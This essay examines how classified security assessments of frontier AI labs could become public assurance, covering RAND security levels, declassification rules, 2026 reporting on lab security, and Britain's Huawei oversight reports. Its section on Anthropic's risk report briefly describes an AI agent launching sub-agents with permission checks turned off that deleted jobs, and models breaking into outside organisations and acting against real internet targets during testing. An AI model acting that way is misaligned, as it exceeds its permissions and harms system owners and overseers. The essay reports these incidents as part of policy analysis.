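# Turning classified assessments of AI lab security into assurance the public can use

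## Model weights, security levels and classified findings

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training the model on enormous quantities of data produces the weights, which contain nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies the file has the model. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to steal their weights. Government security experts can test whether such a theft would succeed. Their findings are usually classified, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may lawfully read them.

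Everyone else has to rely on what officials or the company choose to say in public. Assurance means good grounds for believing such a statement when the reader cannot check it directly. Governments have had to provide assurance before, about foreign telephone equipment, arms treaties, surveillance programmes and power grids, and some of their statements held up far better than others.

### What a thief would gain

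Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are now old, but they illustrate the imbalance. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway.

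Stolen weights appeal to states for more than the saving. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, where the developer cannot monitor or refuse requests, so a foreign intelligence service could use it for hacking or weapons work that the developer would block. The developer also cannot get the copy back. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count rests on press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

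To give companies and policymakers a shared vocabulary, RAND interviewed 32 experts, six of them government information security specialists, and catalogued 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. It estimated which classes of attacker could carry out each one, then defined five security levels according to the attackers a company's defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
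|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organisations, when the target is a top priority |

The same foreign service can belong in either of the bottom two rows, depending on how much it will spend on a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, defines even SL5 only as defences that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. According to anonymous sources in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (December 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3.

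A rating on this scale covers only a model's weights. RAND's later companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sets out a separate set of five levels for the research ideas behind a model. Some of these ideas can be passed on in one short conversation, so a company could protect its files very well and still lose the ideas.

RAND normally wanted public evidence that hackers had used a method before listing it, but it listed a few advanced methods without such evidence because several experts said states had used them. The published scale therefore already relies on some secret knowledge near the top, where a government assessment would matter most.

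### What a serious assessment contains

In a serious test of a lab, the testers, often called a red team, attack the company with its permission and record how far they get. They do much more than check its policies. Their report would contain at least three kinds of material, kept secret for different reasons.

A report's account of an attack path might describe how the assessment team tricked an engineer into giving up a password, moved from that account to a badly configured server, and copied the weights out slowly enough to avoid setting off an alarm. Until the company fixes the weakness behind every step, attackers could use that account as instructions. It also exposes the layout of the company's data centres and the names of its suppliers, which competitors would like to have.

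Judging whether a defence would hold against foreign services also requires intelligence about what those services can do. This intelligence comes from human agents, intercepted messages and allied governments. If a public report mentions a technique, the service that uses it learns that someone has noticed, and may drop it or start looking for the leak.

The testers' methods are sensitive too. A government team may break in through a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. Once the team describes the flaw, the manufacturer fixes it or other hackers exploit it, and either way the government loses the tool. Private testing firms protect their techniques for commercial reasons.

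Company and government secrecy can overlap. In a June 2026 executive order, the Trump administration set up voluntary government testing of new models. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes the terms, which include confidentiality, intellectual-property protection and nondisclosure. The order's classified benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, not how well a lab can keep hackers out. But if the government tested a lab's defences on similar terms, the findings would be subject to both government and company secrecy.

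### Who may classify and declassify

Most frontier developers are American, so the American rules matter most. They come chiefly from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives based a notice on it in August 2026 (ISOO, 2026). Lauren Harper notes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the classification system rests almost entirely on executive order, with nuclear weapons information the main exception. A president could therefore rewrite most of these rules without Congress.

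The order lets the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company's private test report does not qualify merely because its findings are alarming. The subject must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods or "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the harm that disclosure would do: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, it stays unclassified.

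Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, to restrain competition, or to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment. They therefore cannot lawfully classify a finding just because it shows that an AI company performed poorly, though they may be able to classify the unrepaired flaw behind it. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* covers an October 2026 memo in which Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of War, wrote that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications. A "Secret" marking is therefore weak evidence that every line of a document needs protecting.

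Staff who summarise classified material must carry the original markings forward. Before a press officer can publish a paragraph drawn from a Secret report, someone with authority must declassify the content: the official who classified it, that person's successor or supervisor, or an official with a written delegation. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities, after consulting the head of the agency concerned. In exceptional cases, an agency head or senior official may release information that still merits protection because the public interest outweighs the damage, but the order gives nobody a right to challenge that decision in court.

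Much depends, then, on who is intelligence director. In July, President Trump told his acting director, Bill Pulte, that he could declassify whatever he wanted, and a former official warned that doing so carelessly could compromise cyber exploits and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, removed a team that had been declassifying old files, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*. A policy of telling the public about lab security could change as quickly.

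The easiest approach is to plan for release while writing the assessment. The White House order directs officials to put classified material in a separate addendum whenever it makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document, and to mark which portions of any document are classified. An assessment team that did this from the first draft would have much less work later to separate classified from unclassified material.

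### How a tearline works

A tearline is a version of a sensitive intelligence report that agencies can share with more people. It gives the substance of the report but leaves out whatever would identify sources, methods or operations. Its facts and judgements must stay consistent with the original. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), which was still on its list of *Intelligence Community Directives* in 2026.

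If a classified paragraph names a flaw in a lab's login system and the foreign unit known to exploit such flaws, the tearline might state only that a capable foreign service could probably reach the lab's weights.

An agency that wants a tearline asks the agency that wrote the report, stating the intended use and readers, and may propose wording. The originating agency must approve the text. It generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, and it must justify a refusal. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency, and agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. If the originating agency later changes its view of a source's credibility, it must inform the tearline's recipients.

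The directive's rules work well for sharing warnings but less well for public assurance. The procedure is for intelligence agencies, so a journalist or an AI company cannot invoke it. The result may still be classified, only at a lower level. Writers may omit whole categories of information, including counterintelligence and restricted information from foreign governments, and the directive does not require them to list what they omitted. One exception could help a lab. When a raw, unevaluated threat report names a specific American person or domestic target, the agency must issue it with an unclassified tearline. That would warn a company targeted by hackers, but it would not give the public an assessment of the company's defences.

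### Asking for a review, and appealing

Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review. The requester must describe the document precisely enough for the agency to find it, which is hard when the document's existence is secret. The agency must review the document unless an exception applies, such as pending litigation or certain protected operational files, though it may rely on a review less than two years old. It declassifies whatever no longer meets the standard for classification and releases it unless another law allows the agency to withhold it. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified.

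A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, where the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor have seats. The requester can also go to the panel if the agency has not answered an appeal in 180 days or has not made an initial decision in a year. Since August 2026, under the ISOO notice, the panel may vote to send an unanswered request back to the agency, which then gets another year. Someone asking for a lab assessment could wait well over two years for a first answer.

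The panel's decisions are public and bind the whole government, and only the President can overturn them. But when ISOO's director described the changes in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), over 1,200 appeals were waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Such delays make the procedure nearly useless for learning about this year's defences at a fast-moving company. It may be more useful to historians, or to anyone who wants to check an old official statement against the document behind it.

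### Congress and cleared outsiders

U.S. intelligence agencies must by law keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. Whether a test of a private company's defences counts as an intelligence activity may depend on which agency runs it. The committees publish part of what they write and keep the rest classified. For example, *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence budget for fiscal 2026, has a classified annex that any senator may read under the chamber's rules. Members who have read such an annex can tell voters whether they are satisfied but can explain very little of their reasoning.

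Congress can also push for release. It has passed a statute ordering a declassification review of intelligence on the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The House intelligence committee can vote to publish classified material. The President then has five days to object, and an objection can send the question to the full House. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, takes review requests from both chambers.

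Committees could ask the labs directly, but that became harder in late 2026, when an executive order told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests and follow its instructions about what to withhold, or risk losing their contracts (FedScoop, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). OpenAI and Google agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the order plausibly applies to them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional", and a court may agree. Until one does, the executive branch can limit what the committees learn from both of their sources.

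An outside expert can read classified findings once an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Strong public interest in a subject does not establish a need to know. Agencies may waive that requirement only for historical researchers and certain former officials, subject to conditions. In an emergency, agencies may disclose classified information to people without clearance to counter an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This could cover a lab under attack, but the information would remain classified and the lab's staff could not pass it on.

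### What a public statement can convey

Each of these routes ends with a sentence or document that the public can read. It may convey that a test took place, what the testers concluded, or the evidence for the conclusion, and readers can easily infer more than it states.

"Government experts have tested our security" reports an event. The company may have done well or terribly.

To interpret the statement "The company meets SL3", a reader needs to know the date of the assessment, the systems it covered and the attacker the testers were imitating. Testers who reach the weights show that theft is possible, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the weights are safe, because a foreign intelligence service may have more time and tools than the testers had.

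Readers need evidence to judge a conclusion. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must tell readers enough about their sources to assess their quality and scope. A tearline deliberately omits much of this information, so the public gets a judgement with few means of weighing it. Releasing more is also risky, because details that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined.

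Governments have tried many mixtures of event, conclusion and evidence. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who tested? A government agency, a firm that the company pays and the company itself have different access and different reasons to be kind.
2. What did they release? A full report with names removed, a score, a signed certificate and a spokesman's sentence give a reader very different amounts to work with.
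3. What did they withhold, and did they admit it? A reader who knows that a summary leaves out the foreign intelligence can allow for the gap.
4. Who outside could check? This might be a committee, an inspector, a court, a cleared expert or an allied government, and it matters whether any of them could disagree in public.
5. What happened when someone put the statement to the test? A later breach, leak, audit or declassified original sometimes shows whether the public words matched the secret ones. Where nothing of the kind has happened, the statement has not yet earned much credit, however careful it sounded.

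## What the public knows about AI labs' security in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level of defence that should stop criminal gangs but not a skilled foreign intelligence service. The story appeared two days after American officials warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah reported that Reuters could not verify the story and that neither company immediately answered Reuters's questions.

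Two former officials spoke under their own names. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neuberger once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. Both women have the background to judge the labs' security, but Gupta does not report that either had read the assessments, so their remarks make the rating more plausible without confirming it.

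### Who made the assessments

Neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah identifies the assessors, but Faisal (2026) does in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, published on a small Pakistani technology site. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected to how the story described the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

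That detail is unconfirmed, but if correct, it would change what the rating means. An assessor with no access can read a company's policies, interview people who have worked there and study past incidents, but can't check whether a control is switched on or try to steal the weights. The rating would be an informed estimate that could be too high or too low.

Nothing in the coverage suggests that the assessments were secret, either. Daily Sabah describes the companies as "currently classified at" or just below level 3, but "classified" here means "rated". As far as the public can tell, the December story may rest on a think tank's unpublished research and involve no government secrets.

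The rating would not have surprised specialists. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier commentary on AI companies' internal models, had already described frontier labs' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The two judgements may well draw on the same public evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Both companies replied to the Financial Times in general terms. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it had several layers of defence, some using AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. In Newsit's summary, neither company offers a different rating of its own security.

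### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's own documents disclose more than its reply did. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it wrote for itself, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

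*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an outside security writer, summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. (ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's SL3.) The protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers.

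This is the strongest public evidence for the Financial Times story, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. It also fits the phrase "at or just below", because RAND's SL3 includes defence against insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders. A strict assessor could reasonably withhold the full rating for that reason alone.

Anthropic has described the same protections more flatteringly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on a discussion forum, quotes the company's claim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Both descriptions can be true, since most attackers are not foreign intelligence services, but a reader who saw only the quoted one would get a very different impression.

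Anthropic left states out of the standard it set in 2025 because it expected further testing to show that the model would add little to what state programmes could already do. On this view, a stolen model might make a criminal gang far more dangerous but would be of little use to a major intelligence service. Whether that is still true depends on how good the models have become, and Anthropic's August report suggests it is not. The company expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the legitimate routes to its models, for example by checking customers more strictly. It also expects attackers to improve faster than defenders, and it is using more data centres, run by providers whose security varies.

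The forum essay defends stopping at SL3 on different grounds. It argues that SL3 suits current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Real assurance would take SL5, but the essay argues that a careful company shouldn't build SL5 defences alone while less careful rivals rush ahead. Rosen, now head of research at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a similar point about cost. Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near the weights. Rosen said such measures would slow the companies down and carry a real economic cost, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the story. If that argument is right, it supports government requirements that bind every lab at once, which is roughly what Neuberger asked for.

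### Controls, gaps and redactions

Anthropic lists ten controls on access to its weights. One limits how fast data can leave its network, so a thief would need a long time to copy a very large file. Two people must approve any access to the weights. Only approved programs may run, staff use physical security keys, and users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

The company then blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Readers know that most of the controls have caveats, so they can't fully rely on any one of them. Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring, explaining that it wanted to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. In both cases it disclosed that it had left something out, which press statements usually don't do.

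The incidents in the report are more informative than the list. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out and reported that nobody had reached the weights. The contractors could use the model but had no copy of it. Headlines about a "breach" can easily obscure this difference.

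Another case is more relevant to the risk from insiders. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic had neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI, and it discovered the agents only because the jobs disappeared. A disloyal employee with the same freedom might have been harder to detect. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive machines.

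A company can also be honestly mistaken about its own defences. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its data-labelling contractors. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. This failure was unrelated to weight theft, but during that time a spokesman could have said in good faith that the filters were running, unaware that they were off for contractors.

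### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's recent statements about spies are less specific. In November 2026 the company told the Financial Times that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. An FBI veteran runs its corporate security, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. These steps suggest that the company takes the threat seriously, but they don't show how far an attacker would get.

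Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In the filing for its November stock market listing, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after hiring. Companies can face legal action for misleading investors, so these disclosures deserve more trust than a press statement, although lawyers tend to list every possible risk.

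The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) tied the company's security plans to RAND's scale. It described the first step above ordinary industry controls as approximately RAND's third level, which implies that Google's starting point was lower. The framework set out what Google intended to do as its models became more dangerous, but did not report how well the company's defences worked.

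### Outside checks

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by researchers from MIT, Oxford, Stanford and many other institutions, says that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Some checks have started since. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has repaired. The exercise did not test whether an attacker could reach the model weights.

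In September, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and that no standards for the work exist yet. These evaluators could see things that RAND reportedly could not, but Anthropic would be paying for their work. Without a standard, two firms could also examine the same lab and reach different verdicts.

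Congress has had mixed success with direct questions. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations during testing, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for details. A follow-up letter from his office lists the questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether it could now affirm that there had been no other such incidents among the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. A member of Congress can publish a complaint about a poor answer, but a letter alone does not force a company to give a better one.

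### Testing the model or testing the lab

Most government testing of AI measures what a model can do. In a test of hacking ability, for example, officials record whether the model can break into a target. In a test of a lab's defences, the lab itself is the target. A model's hacking ability doesn't show how secure its developer is, though it does make the model more worth stealing.

The classified hacking benchmarks set up by Executive Order 14409 in June 2026 test models rather than the labs' own security. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, and it reported running one challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several of them. In ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The public therefore has a count of the model's actions against other people's systems, but there appears to be no public count of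 attempts on Anthropic's own network. Even tests of models depend on the labs' cooperation. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also mainly evaluates models. In 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so American officials can publish such findings, at least when the developer is a foreign competitor.

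Two other government efforts deal more directly with the labs' defences. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security, contains provisions on protecting models, and the NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center. American agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't indicate how capable the systems are. The NSA would be an obvious choice to test a lab because it knows what foreign intelligence services can do, but that knowledge would also make its findings among the hardest to publish.

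### Who has to publish anything

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor might examine how a company guards its model weights. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the public could not insist on seeing the auditor's findings.

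California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can comply by describing its security practices, without publishing what anyone found by attacking them.

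Officials often learn more than the public does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models misused real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. It leaves out the names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses and partly at the organisations' request, and gives less detail than it otherwise would have. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

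Much of what the government learns may now reach one official. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The force has 120 days to produce a report. If it examines the labs' defences, Clayton will have the findings and, as Director, considerable power to release them. If it examines only what the models can do, even a fully public report would not confirm the December rating.

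## Britain's public reports on Huawei's engineering

British officials once published much of the kind of detail about telecoms equipment that the public lacks about AI labs. From 2015 to 2021, a government-led board issued annual reports on equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese supplier to several British phone and broadband networks. The board named the company, stated how confident it was that Britain could manage the risk and, in some years, gave pages of technical evidence.

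### A Huawei laboratory working for GCHQ

The evidence came from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff of about 40 worked for Britain's network operators and for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the work. Permanent staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months.

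The staff examined Huawei's source code and tested equipment in replicas of the operators' networks. The NCSC, the operators and the centre set priorities together, and an NCSC technical director approved the programme. They aimed to examine every product relevant to national security at least once every two years. In 2018 the centre completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole network designs.

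When the staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. The NCSC could then judge the national risk while the operators protected their networks and Huawei wrote a fix. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details until Britain had dealt with it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records that the centre did so in 2019 but does not identify the flaw.

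The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014 to check that the centre was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Other seats went to Huawei's British managers, the centre's director, government departments and the operators BT and Vodafone. Members worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. The board reported every year to the National Security Adviser, who decided how widely to distribute the report. The board's terms of reference did not require publication.

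### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The early conclusions were reassuring. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion.

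Both verdicts were weaker than they sounded, because for years Huawei's headquarters had sent the centre only part of its products' source code. The centre had been trying since 2011 to prove that the code it examined matched the software in British networks, and the missing code was one reason it failed. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send all the code, and it did so during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one. The board had described the gap in its 2017 report but left the headline conclusion unchanged, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the problem.

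The Oversight Board downgraded its assurance in July 2018. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" that all the risks "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board still could not trace the code the centre examined to the software operators ran. Huawei's products also contained other companies' software, some of which the suppliers would stop supporting in 2020, often before Huawei planned to retire the products. The board praised the centre's staff and attributed the downgrade to Huawei's engineering.

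In March 2019 the board changed its wording again, offering only limited assurance that the risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term". It added that operators would struggle to manage the risks of new Huawei products until the company fixed its underlying processes. The 2020 report repeated both points.

"Limited assurance" is easy to misunderstand. Near the end of its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board explained that the phrase referred to whether the centre could keep supplying the information people needed to manage the risk, not to the security of British networks at the time. The 2018 report had used the phrase without this explanation, and the board did not include a short version in its summary until 2020.

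### What the board disclosed in 2019

The 2019 report contains the most striking technical evidence. In its briefing *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden called the report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's products by any national government up to then, and thought it strengthened American officials' case against the company.

One set of findings concerned how Huawei turned source code into products. Software tools convert source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre's staff read source code, so they needed to show that it would produce the binary in British networks. Otherwise they might approve one program while the networks ran another. Huawei put forward four products for a trial of this check. By the end of 2018, the centre had matched source code to binary for one, a piece of broadband equipment, but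 British operators could not install that version because it depended on software their networks could not accommodate. Checks on the other three were unfinished.

The problem was Huawei's build process. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of the tools were long out of support or could produce different results from the same code. The NCSC concluded that it would be better to redesign the process from scratch. It also warned that a match between the centre's build and Huawei's would show only that the centre had examined the right code, which could still be bad.

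Other findings came from comparing two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to the network. Both included OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt connections. The older version had 70 full copies of four OpenSSL releases, plus 304 partial copies of 14 releases. When someone discovers a flaw, engineers have to repair each copy separately and can easily miss one. The newer version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

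The centre also counted how often the base station's software used unsafe functions to copy data in memory. These functions don't check that the data will fit into the space reserved for it. If the programmer doesn't check either, an attacker who sends an oversized message may be able to overwrite other parts of memory and take control. Huawei's coding rules required its developers to use safe functions, which include this check. The counts below cover one circuit board that handles traffic from untrusted sources.

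| What the function does | Safe calls | Unsafe calls | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a block of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copies text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Formats text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

Some code gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a reviewer looking for banned functions could overlook it. The NCSC wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". This is a serious charge to publish about a named company, and the board printed examples of the code to support it.

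Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software. The board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

### Publishing defects without publishing attacks

The board mostly described kinds of flaw and how common they were, without saying where to find them. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018, but the public learned only the categories, which included default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in software that outsiders could reach. The board did not name the maker of an ageing operating system inside many products. It gave the percentage of affected circuit boards that Huawei and the operators had dealt with, but never how many there were or where they were. The centre found critical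 flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, and the board described them only after Huawei had patched them.

The OpenSSL findings went further by identifying a type of product and a library with known flaws, which would have given an attacker somewhere to start. The risk was probably modest, because most operators' network designs limited who could send messages to equipment that was not meant to face the public. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it needed the detail to justify its lower level of assurance and to help operators without a seat on the board understand their own risks.

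Each year from 2017 to 2021 the board also agreed that it did not need a confidential annex. Its reports from 2018 onwards stated that the published text "represents the full analysis and assessment", so readers knew that no secret chapter contradicted it. Access to the underlying evidence was more restricted. The auditors' full report was confidential, members could not disclose information without its owner's consent, and the board considered Huawei's requests to treat particular matters as commercially sensitive.

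### Bad engineering or a hostile state

In 2019 and again in 2020, the NCSC wrote that it "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". It blamed a lack of basic engineering competence and poor security habits. The evidence fits that explanation, since hundreds of stray copies of a software library look like carelessness and would be of little use to a spy who wanted a hidden way in.

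The statement covers only the defects that the centre found. The centre could not match most of the source code to the software in the networks, so it could hardly have ruled out a deliberate change made between the two. The NCSC also noted that a range of attackers could exploit accidental flaws, and those attackers would include Chinese ones.

Some press coverage dropped this caution. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the watchdog had "ruled out" Chinese state interference as the cause. Skadden's lawyers stayed closer to the original, writing that officials did not believe interference was responsible.

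### Who checked the centre

Huawei paid the people examining it, and the board's main safeguard for their independence was an annual audit by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. The government paid for the audit under the board's terms of reference. Auditors with security clearance examined whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, staffing, purchasing, work programme or reporting, or by failing to supply what the centre needed. They never reported a serious problem.

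There were smaller problems. Huawei was often late in sending equipment or code. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, although the board was satisfied that this did not harm the centre's work. In three cases during 2019, Huawei received a report on a low-impact flaw before the NCSC and the operators did, and the centre changed its system to stop this happening again. Huawei's letter authorising the director to manage the centre's money and staff also expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it.

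The independent audit was narrow in scope. The auditors did not assess the staff's technical skill, the quality of their tests or whether the whole arrangement made sense. They also did not check who could get into the building or the computer systems, so a clean audit did not show that Huawei could not read the centre's files. Government security teams separately judged the centre's new building secure enough, and the NCSC reviewed the technical work every year.

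That gave GCHQ and its NCSC a lot of control. They led the appointment of the centre's senior staff, approved its programme, judged its competence and wrote the technical part of the board's report. They also chaired the board and had the final say on it. The strategy under review was largely their own. In 2019 the NCSC wrote that the discovery of so many problems was "an indication of the model working properly", and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* repeated the phrase almost exactly. This is partly right, since a testing centre ought to find faults, but no result could count against the arrangement if good results are reassuring and bad results prove that the testing works.

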